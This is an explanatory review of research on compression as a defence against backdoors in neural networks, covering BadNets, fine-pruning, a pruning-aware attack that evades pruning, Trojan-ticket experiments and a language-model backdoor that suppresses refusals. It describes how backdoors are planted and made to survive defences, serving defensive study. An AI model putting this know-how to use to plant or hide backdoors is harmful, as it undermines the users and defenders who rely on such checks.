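# Compression as a defence against backdoors in neural networks

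## What a backdoor is, what spare capacity means, and how models are compressed

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or phrase, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a well-known example in *BadNets*. Their classifier for US street signs recognises ordinary signs but classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a certain sticker is on it. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan.

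Compression methods make a trained network smaller or reduce the computation it needs. Engineers developed them to save memory and energy, and since 2018 security researchers have also studied them as a defence against backdoors. The reasoning is that a network that performs its task and also hides a second behaviour must have had room for both, so shrinking it to what the task requires should remove the hidden behaviour. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argue in *Fine-Pruning* that attacked networks must have "spare learning capacity", because the attacks succeed without harming normal performance. Other accounts dispute that compression is a sound defence. One holds that a network learns the trigger as a feature of its training data strong enough to outlast pruning. Another holds that attackers can exploit compression itself.

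### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoored classifier with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs (those without the trigger) that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes the attack success rate only on inputs from outside the attacker's target class, because an input already in that class would count as a success even without a backdoor. When the attacker wants any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues use 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs), so attack success rates from different papers are not always the same quantity.

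A successful attack barely reduces a network's accuracy on clean inputs. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, summarised by Guo and colleagues, one training image in ten carried the trigger. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean digits fell by 0.17%.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show why the loss is so small in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their inputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those inputs along a trigger direction and flips their labels. For a linear classifier trained on this mixture, with a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the two numbers are

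clean accuracy = Φ(S) + O(π²)

attack success rate = Φ(−S) + c·π + O(π²)

Here S is the distance from each cluster's centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the noise; Φ is the normal distribution function; and c is a positive constant that grows with the square of the trigger's strength. The attack's gain is proportional to the poisoned fraction, while the change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of that fraction. At 1% poisoning those factors are 0.01 and 0.0001, so a user who tests the model only on clean data would see very little change.

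### The attacker and the defender

Some attackers can change only the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a dataset before releasing it and doesn't know the architecture of the network the victim will train or its loss function, the quantity that training minimises. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) names GitHub and Hugging Face as places where a victim might download such a dataset. Guo and colleagues call this situation partial control. In their version, the attacker may know the architecture and training settings but cannot change them.

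A supplier who controls training can do far more than poison data. In Gu and colleagues' setting, a user either sends data and a network design to an outside firm or downloads a finished model and adapts it. The supplier may add poisoned examples, change the training procedure or set individual weights by hand. For protection, the user tests the model on held-out data that the supplier has not seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed target. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that Gu and colleagues' original attack worked by poisoning data, although their threat model allowed much more.

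The difference matters for compression because a supplier can influence where in the network the backdoor ends up, whereas a data poisoner leaves that to ordinary training. Suppliers also have a reason to consider compression even if users aren't thinking about security, since many users prune models to reduce running costs. Guo and colleagues therefore list survival under pruning and retraining among the requirements of a practical attack.

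In most of this literature, the defender is the person who receives the finished model. The defender has the weights and perhaps a small set of clean inputs, but does not know the trigger or whether one exists. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, as compression does. They describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption, but consider access to the clean training data itself unrealistic for widely circulated models.

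Guo and colleagues consider a defence good if it keeps clean accuracy close to its old value and brings the attack success rate close to zero. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the attack success rate, so they have to decide how far to compress by watching clean accuracy alone. Researchers know the trigger in their own experiments and can measure both, yet Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy. A low attack success rate proves little without clean accuracy, because a network that guesses at random among a hundred classes also has a low attack success rate.

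### Spare capacity

Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, which is called over-parameterisation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that such networks can fit even random labels. They replaced the true labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and a network of about 1.6 million parameters still fitted every training label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. The same network reached between 86% and 89% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with the training settings unchanged. They also constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can assign any labels to n points in d dimensions.

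Researchers still debate why such networks nonetheless do well on new data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the question as open. Whatever the explanation, a network that can memorise arbitrary labels appears to have ample room for one more rule, such as the backdoor "this sticker means speed limit".

Spare capacity is a model's ability to fit further behaviour without losing accuracy on its task. The condition about accuracy is important because fitting more can make a model worse at its task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The error rose because the false labels were attached to ordinary images. A backdoor attaches its false labels to a pattern that clean inputs do not contain, so learning it can reduce accuracy much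 less.

A model's capacity to memorise data is limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style language models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise, and estimated that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter before memorisation levels off. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 450 megabytes. The same network may be full after training on one dataset but have capacity to spare after training on another. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyses backdoors using a different measure, memorization capacity, which is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on the real data.

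### How compression works

Pruning deletes weights, neurons or channels (groups of neurons that share one filter). Pruning by magnitude removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Pruning by activity records each neuron's average output on clean inputs and removes the least active neurons first. Liu and colleagues' defence, fine-pruning, adds a short retraining on clean data. Other methods rank weights by sensitivity, an estimate of how much the loss would change without them. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes single weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters.

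Quantisation stores weights or activations at lower numerical precision, for instance as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a common form in which the student is smaller and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, which carry more information than its top answer alone. Other versions also match internal features. Pruning and quantisation modify the weights the defender received, while distillation normally produces new ones.

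According to *MUC-G4* (2025), quantisation works because networks tolerate a little noise, and pruning works because a trained network doesn't need all its components. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes and retrained the rest. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million, while its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16, a larger classifier, shrank from 138 million parameters to 10.3 million, also with no loss of accuracy.

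Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove only about half of AlexNet's connections before accuracy suffered. Retraining let them remove nine tenths, because the surviving weights changed to compensate for the deleted ones. Their result therefore does not show that nine tenths of the network had been idle.

Something similar can happen without retraining. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", which a language model should complete with "Mary". A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, retrieves the name. In a 410-million-parameter model, they reduced ten of these heads to 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead over the wrong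 one fell by 1.70 logits (the model's raw scores), but the lead itself fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the network compensated.

This compensation was weaker in larger models. When enough heads were switched off to remove 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered the entire loss, while a 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a quarter of it. A level of compression that one model tolerates may therefore damage a larger one. A defender also cannot conclude from steady clean accuracy after pruning that the deleted parts had no function on clean inputs, because the remaining parts may have compensated.

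### Three claims in one argument

The case for compression as a defence combines three claims that are easily confused. The capacity claim is that a backdoor can exist only where the model has spare capacity. The location claim is that the backdoor sits in parts of the network that clean inputs do not use. The removal claim is that compressing the model removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

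Whether a network has spare capacity, whether a backdoor uses that capacity, and whether compression removes the backdoor are separate questions. A network may have plenty of spare capacity but carry the backdoor in neurons that its normal task also needs. The backdoor may also sit in idle neurons while the chosen compression method deletes different ones. Distillation might remove a backdoor that nobody can locate.

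An invented classifier with two weights illustrates this. It outputs the sign of x1 + 3·x2. On clean inputs, x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 is always 0, so the output is the sign of x1, which is correct. The trigger sets x2 to 0.5. The score is then x1 + 1.5, which is at least 0.5, so the classifier labels every triggered input positive.

A defender who prunes by activity removes x2 first, because it is always 0 on clean inputs. The network then classifies by the sign of x1 alone, so clean accuracy stays at 100% and the trigger has no effect. Pruning by magnitude fails on the same network. It removes x1 first, because the weight on x1 is 1 and the weight on x2 is 3. The score is then 3·x2, which is 0 for every clean input, so clean accuracy falls to chance, while triggered inputs still score 1.5 and are classified as positive. The location claim is true of this network, but whether the removal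 claim holds depends entirely on the rule for choosing which weights to prune.

The same inputs can also be written in coordinates turned by 45 degrees, u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x2 − x1)/√2. The score becomes 2.83·u + 1.41·v, and the classifier gives the same answer as before on every input. On clean inputs, u equals x1/√2 and v equals −x1/√2, so both are equally active and activity gives no basis for choosing which to prune. Deleting the smaller weight leaves a score of 2·(x1 + x2), which still classifies every clean input correctly. With the trigger, this score is 2·(x1 + 0.5), which is positive whenever x1 exceeds −0.5, so if x1 is uniform the trigger still works on half of the negative inputs. Deleting the larger weight leaves x2 − x1, which reverses every clean answer.

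The classifier that keeps only u is also a problem for the capacity claim. The task needs its only weight, yet the trigger still works half of the time. One may reply that this is no longer a planted backdoor, since an honest trainer using only u would get the same classifier. Similarly, Seddik and Seddik do not count a trigger as a backdoor if a classifier trained on clean data already responds to it.

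Real networks seem to resemble the rotated case in that their redundancy lies in combinations of many weights, not in particular weights or neurons that one could simply delete. This is how Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) interpret their results in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. They trained small student networks to imitate a teacher network of known width and counted how many directions in weight space a student needed to retain its performance. The count rose by 10.8 per added neuron for students narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width, although each neuron added 21 parameters. The number of parameters that three pruning methods had to keep nevertheless continued to grow. The experiments were small, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the count did not level off with width.

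Some experiments also give direct signs that the location claim can fail. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, and pruned the neurons that fired least on clean inputs until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points. The attack success rate did not change in three combinations of dataset and network, and fell by at most 28 points in the others. According to the paper, this happened because the attacker had left all labels correct, so the network learned the trigger in neurons that also served its normal task. In language models, the outcome may depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that when whole attention heads or layers were removed, a backdoor that suppresses refusals deteriorated faster than the model's general ability. A backdoor that steers the sentiment of the output persisted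 under pruning, and in some cases grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated.

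## The view that backdoors sit in idle neurons and can be pruned away

The view that backdoors sit in idle neurons goes back to what Gu and colleagues saw when they looked inside networks they had backdoored themselves. They started from the design an attacker would use if free to choose the architecture: two networks side by side, one for the user's task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that replaces the first network's answer whenever the second detects a trigger. The user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker needs weights that make a single ordinary network do both jobs. If training on poisoned data produces something close to the two-network design, the trigger detector will be a separate part of the network that does nothing on clean inputs. A defender could then look for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and delete them.

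### Dedicated neurons in BadNets

Their first experiment used the MNIST digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. In one version of the attack, the network had to classify each triggered digit as the next digit up, so that a 3 with the trigger became a 4. The average error on clean digits was 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor and 0.48% for the backdoored network. On triggered digits, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's intended answer only 0.56% of the time.

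Shifting the label of every triggered digit by one is harder to learn than the usual attack, in which every triggered input gets the same label. A network that outputs "5" whenever the corner pixel is bright can ignore the rest of the image, but to shift the label it has to recognise both the digit and the trigger. A small network learned to do this with no loss of accuracy on clean digits, which is good evidence that it had spare capacity.

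To locate the backdoor, Gu and colleagues inspected the network's first layer, which has only 16 filters. For both kinds of trigger, some filters appeared dedicated to recognising it. They took this to suggest that only a few neurons in the deeper layers would represent the trigger.

Their US traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer. They suggest that this is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. Early layers of an image network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes, so detecting the trigger may have taken several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the other neurons' activity. They found this by comparing each neuron's average output over clean images with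 its average over triggered images.

A further experiment indicates that these neurons cause the misclassification rather than merely accompany it. Gu and colleagues adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its fully connected layers, and amplified the three groups by increasing their input weights. Without amplification, the Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. This fell to 45.1% with twentyfold amplification and 30.8% with hundredfold. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%. Amplifying a silent neuron should change little, so the groups were probably not completely silent on clean Swedish signs, and the separation between the two behaviours, though strong, may have been imperfect.

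Gu and colleagues ended by suggesting that defenders could identify the sections of a network that are never active during validation and inspect them.

### The pruning defence

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, turned this suggestion into a defence. They first repeated the observation on a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, where the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. Their networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, so a dormant neuron outputs zero.

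The defender prunes neurons in order of activity, starting with the one whose average output on clean validation inputs is lowest. They measure clean accuracy after each deletion and stop once it falls below a preset limit. Pruning this way removed the trigger from the two-weight classifier described earlier. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron (here, a whole output channel) has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

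"Fine-Pruning" (Liu et al., 2018) found that pruning passes through roughly three phases. The defender first deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. The defender then deletes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds steady. In the last phase, the defender starts deleting neurons that the task needs, and stops when clean accuracy begins to fall.

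The defender can measure only clean accuracy, which stays flat through the first two phases, so they cannot tell whether the backdoor is intact or gone. Accuracy falls only in the third phase, so the defender has to accept some loss to be reasonably sure that the second phase is over. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

They tested the defence on three attacks from earlier research:

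- **Faces.** The network identifies 1,283 people from video images. A particular pair of sunglasses makes it identify any wearer as one chosen person.
- **Speech.** The network recognises spoken digits. A noise pattern makes it output the next digit up.
- **Traffic signs.** The network distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. A Post-it note makes it choose either of the wrong categories.

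Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The defender used only clean data to decide the order in which to remove neurons. In each case the success rate dropped sharply once enough neurons were gone, while clean accuracy was still close to its original value. These results are the best direct evidence for the view.

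The backdoor's success rate dropped only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The layer had spare capacity, since it could lose two thirds of its neurons with almost no effect on accuracy. But a user who deleted half of the layer to save computation would have kept a working backdoor along with full accuracy.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then raised an objection to their own defence. Pruning relies on clean and triggered inputs activating different neurons, which a supplier who controls training may be able to prevent. In their pruning-aware attack, the supplier confines the normal task and the backdoor to the same small set of neurons. The layer's other neurons are decoys, which are dormant on clean inputs and play no part in the backdoor. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first therefore removes the decoys before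 the neurons that carry the backdoor.

One neuron can serve both clean inputs and a backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires, and not only on whether it fires. It could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. As an invented example of the first possibility, suppose that a neuron's output a lies between 0 and 2 on clean inputs, and that the network computes three class scores from it: 0 for class A, a − 1 for class B, and 2a − 5 for class C. On clean inputs, A wins when a is below 1, B wins when a is above 1, and C never wins. A trigger that raises a to 6 produces scores of 0, 5 and 7, so the network answers C. Deleting the neuron would remove the backdoor, but the network could then no longer distinguish A from B on clean inputs.

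The attack worked in all three networks. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant for both clean and triggered inputs. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, Liu and colleagues confined the clean and backdoor behaviours to between 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons. Before any defence, clean accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary attack. The attack success rate was also unchanged on faces and speech, but on traffic signs it was 90% instead of 99%.

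Pruning now worked poorly. On face recognition, the attack success rate did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. On speech recognition, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell gradually together, and reducing the attack success rate to the earlier 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. On traffic signs, pruning reduced clean accuracy while the attack success rate stayed high.

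These results show that a backdoor can exist without dedicated neurons, so backdoors do not always sit in idle ones. They do not show how often this happens when the attacker can only poison a dataset and cannot deliberately arrange it.

### Fine-pruning

They responded to the pruning-aware attack by following pruning with fine-tuning, a short retraining on clean data. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful hardware in their experiments, while training a large model from scratch can take days.

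Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness to pruning. Training adjusts a neuron's weights according to their effect on the error, and a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input has no effect on the error. Retraining on clean data will therefore leave a backdoor in dormant neurons mostly untouched, though it may overwrite one in neurons that clean inputs also use. Fine-pruning covers both cases by pruning the dormant neurons and then retraining the rest, so an attacker who avoids dormant neurons to survive pruning still exposes the backdoor to retraining.

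The table gives the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured, with clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning in the last column.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
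| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8% → 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% → 87.4% |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated the face and speech backdoors. It never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it improved it. Liu and colleagues treated the choice of defence as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. On speech, fine-pruning scored 0.97 against the ordinary attack and 0.99 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning scored 0.56 and 0.47. The same calculation for traffic signs gives 0.59 and 0.51 for fine-pruning, and −0.06 and 0.45 for fine-tuning. On faces the two defences are practically equal. A defender therefore has good reason to prune before fine-tuning, whichever attack they expect.

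Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining 29% and 37% on traffic signs look worse than they are, because the attacker wanted any wrong answer and so every mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success. A network without a backdoor also makes mistakes when a sticker covers part of a sign. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, such a network classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square. By the formula for untargeted attacks, that is an "attack success rate" of about 9%. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their networks separately, but ordinary mistakes probably explain less than a third of the success rate that remained after fine-pruning, so some of the backdoor seems to have survived.

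Two other results in the table do not fit the dormant-neuron explanation. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor completely, although Liu and colleagues had seen that this backdoor used neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, which retraining should have left unchanged. Perhaps those neurons were not entirely silent, or perhaps changes elsewhere in the network were enough to disconnect them. In the pruning-aware attack on speech, pruning should have removed only decoys. Yet fine-tuning alone left the attack with a 52% success rate, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to zero, so pruning must have helped in some way other than by deleting backdoor neurons.

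How much fine-pruning supports the case for compression depends on the attack. Against the ordinary attack on traffic signs, pruning accounted for most of the improvement. Pruning alone cut the attack's success rate to 35%, while fine-tuning alone cut it only to 92%. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning alone was useless and the defence depended on retraining, which does not make a network smaller. Fine-pruning's success there is evidence that retraining on clean data can overwrite a backdoor, but it does not support the claim that backdoors sit in idle neurons.

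Liu and colleagues could not rule out an attack that survives their defence. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and might find weights from which retraining on clean data leads to a network that still contains the backdoor. The researchers suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch, but they did not know how much would be necessary. They tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and were unsure whether the defence would work on other kinds of network.

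Fine-pruning did less well in later tests. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with *Fine-Pruning*, reports several backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning these neurons greatly reduced clean accuracy, and retraining could not recover the loss. The paper also compares fine-pruning with other defences, including its own, on eight backdoored image classifiers. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to below 4% in three of them but left it between 24% and 42% in three others. The last two networks had three triggers each, and in one the sunglasses trigger still worked 68% of the time.

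Fine-pruning also reduced these networks' clean accuracy by between 3.2 and 8.9 percentage points, far more than in the original experiments. One network used a sunglasses trigger and the same face dataset as the 2018 paper, so the comparison is fairly close. Fine-pruning left that attack's success rate at 30% and reduced clean accuracy from 97.9% to 91.4%, whereas the original experiment had reached a 0% success rate with no loss of accuracy. Veldanda and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but several of them had invented fine-pruning and so had little reason to make it look bad.

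The result also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared many attacks and defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the success of attacks after fine-pruning first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. The same happened with plain fine-tuning, which the study examined more closely. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean retraining examples correctly, so retraining had few errors to correct and barely changed the network. At 10% poisoning, it classified 92% correctly, and retraining changed it much more. An attacker who poisons a moderate share of the data and keeps the model accurate on clean data may therefore also protect the backdoor from the fine-tuning step of fine-pruning.

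Wu and colleagues also found that most defences easily remove the kind of backdoor that *BadNets* introduced. The view that backdoors sit in idle neurons may therefore have come from networks that were unusually easy cases. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes later pruning methods that rank neurons by properties other than inactivity, such as sensitivity to adversarial noise.

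### What compressed networks forget

Research on ordinary networks gives another reason to expect compression to remove backdoors. If compression mainly changes how a model handles rare and unusual inputs, it might delete a rarely used backdoor without anyone having to find its neurons. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which inputs a network handles less accurately after compression.

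They trained 30 networks at each level of compression to separate the effects of compression from random differences between training runs. They pruned by magnitude, gradually during training. For every test image, they compared the most common answer among the pruned networks with the most common answer among the unpruned ones, and called the image a pruning identified exemplar if the two differed.

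On ImageNet, removing half of the weights reduced average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, and removing 90% reduced it to 72.60%. At 90%, the damage was very uneven, and the accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. The most common answer changed for about 10% of the ImageNet test images, compared with about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task was to tell blond from dark hair.

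The affected images were difficult even for uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which had been affected by pruning. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The participants considered the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Affected images also more often contained several objects. Hooker and colleagues concluded that uncompressed networks seem to use most of their capacity to represent uncommon examples.

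Light pruning affected ImageNet classes more evenly than quantisation did at the same average accuracy. Pruning 30% of the weights and using 8-bit integers throughout, the most aggressive form of quantisation tested, both gave 76.46% accuracy, but the pruning significantly affected 68 classes and the quantisation 119. Pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected 637 classes, but it also reduced overall accuracy much more than quantisation did.

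This research supports one part of the case for pruning. It shows that compression can change a model's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs while barely changing its overall accuracy, which is the effect a defender wants on triggered inputs. It also suggests how much damage the stopping rule could allow. At 90% pruning on ImageNet, accuracy fell by about four percentage points and answers changed on a tenth of all images. Liu and colleagues allowed a similar loss of accuracy. Their method pruned by activity in a single layer, so it may not do the same damage, but a defender who watches only average accuracy would not see which inputs are affected.

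The analogy is weaker on its most important point, because the network saw many triggered inputs in training, even though the defender's clean data contains none. In the traffic-sign experiment, Liu and colleagues added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the training set carried the trigger. In the speech experiment, 300 of 3,300 recordings did. The atypical images in ImageNet are unusual in many different ways, and a network may have to learn them almost one by one, but poisoned examples all share a pattern that predicts the attacker's label, so a single rule covers them.

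Poisoned examples are also not usually hard to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that, under all nine attacks it tested, the average training loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. It fell faster for stronger attacks. The paper concludes that the backdoor task is much easier than the clean one. Some poisoned examples still had a high loss, but the typical one is very different from a photograph that is hard to learn because it could show either of two kinds of crab.

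Hooker and colleagues tested no triggers, and they pruned during training, while a defender prunes a finished network. Their results therefore do not show how pruning affects a backdoor. If the pattern they found carries over, it favours the attacker, because pruning would first damage the network's handling of difficult clean images, and a backdoor learned as an easy rule from many training examples would be among the last things to go.

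## The view that triggers are learned as strong features that outlast pruning

A trigger is easy to learn because one simple rule covers all the poisoned examples. On the opposing view, the network should therefore learn the trigger quickly and depend on it heavily, and compression should impair difficult distinctions between clean classes before it impairs the response to the trigger. Moderate compression would then leave the backdoor in place, and extreme compression would leave a network that can do little except respond to the trigger.

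### How quickly networks learn a trigger

The best evidence on how fast networks learn triggers comes from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which trained a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images poisoned. In six of the nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images was still declining steadily. Poisoning a larger share of the data made the loss on poisoned images fall even faster. The paper argues that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either work less often or require more poisoned data. Two of the attacks still succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

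Another experiment in the paper suggests that this backdoor was also persistent once learned. The researchers took a network with a BadNets backdoor and discarded the fifth of its training images that looked most likely to be poisoned. A new network trained from scratch on the remaining images had an attack success rate of 11%, so training on those images alone did not effectively create the backdoor. When the researchers continued training all layers of the backdoored network on the same images, its attack success rate stayed at 99%. Retraining only the last layers reduced it to 22%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 85% to 78%.

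### What makes a feature strong

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give the idea of a strong feature an exact definition. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average output of a trained model on an input with this feature, when exactly k of its training examples also have it. They take the output to be the classification margin, which measures how clearly the model prefers the input's label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is then

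s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more training example that contains it. One experiment measured this by putting a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelling those images as a single class, and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Models that had seen more images with red squares had larger margins on such images, but their margins on clean images did not change.

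Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest of the features that appear in the same number of training examples. They reason that the trigger has little effect on a model trained without poisoned examples and a large effect on a model trained with all p of them, so its strength must be high for some number of poisoned examples, k, between 0 and p. This does not show that the trigger is the strongest feature at the k their method uses, so they also tested the assumption.

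In seven of eight CIFAR-10 settings, a randomly chosen poisoned example ranked above a randomly chosen clean one in estimated strength at least 97% of the time. In the remaining setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the figure was 61%. The models there were trained on so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was practically zero. Training on smaller subsets raised the figure to 99%.

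Under this definition, a backdoor taught by thousands of examples can have zero strength because the network has already learned it thoroughly. Strength here measures how readily training data install a trigger, and does not directly measure whether the resulting weights survive pruning.

They also argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the trained model then tended to classify other objects with hats as cats. Training on unmodified ImageNet had a similar effect, in that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball". If triggers are features like any other, whether pruning removes them will depend on properties such as how active their neurons are or how large their weights are, and not simply on their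 being foreign to the task.

### The winning Trojan ticket

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, tested directly what pruning does to a trigger. They built on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone. The usual way to find this subnetwork is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network.
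2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
3. Return the surviving weights to the values they had early in training, here after the third pass through the data.
4. Train again and repeat.

Ten rounds of pruning leave about 11% of the weights, and 34 rounds leave about 0.05%. Chen and colleagues trained only on poisoned data, in which 1% of images carried the trigger, and assumed the person pruning had no clean data. They kept the trained weights after the last round and called the result a Trojan ticket.

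Their main experiments used a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the upper right corner as the trigger. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both stayed near their original values until they had removed about 90% of the weights. With a coloured patch, clean accuracy fell well below the attack success rate once more than 99% of the weights were gone. One subnetwork, which kept about one weight in two thousand, had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With a grey patch, the gap was clearest once more than 99.97% of the weights were gone. They call such a subnetwork, which keeps the backdoor but can no longer do the task, a winning Trojan ticket.

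Similar results were reported for three other architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-100), for CIFAR-100 and for a nine-class version of ImageNet. The pattern also appeared in a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct.

A winning Trojan ticket cannot classify clean images, so a defender would never deploy one. The result below 90% is stronger evidence against the claim that pruning removes backdoors, because there the network remained usable and the backdoor still worked.

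The winning ticket's high attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy are not enough to show that it still detects the trigger. A network that predicted the attacker's target class for every image, with or without the trigger, would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. A network with almost no weights left might well give nearly the same answer every time. To rule this out, one would need to know how often the ticket predicts the target class on clean images.

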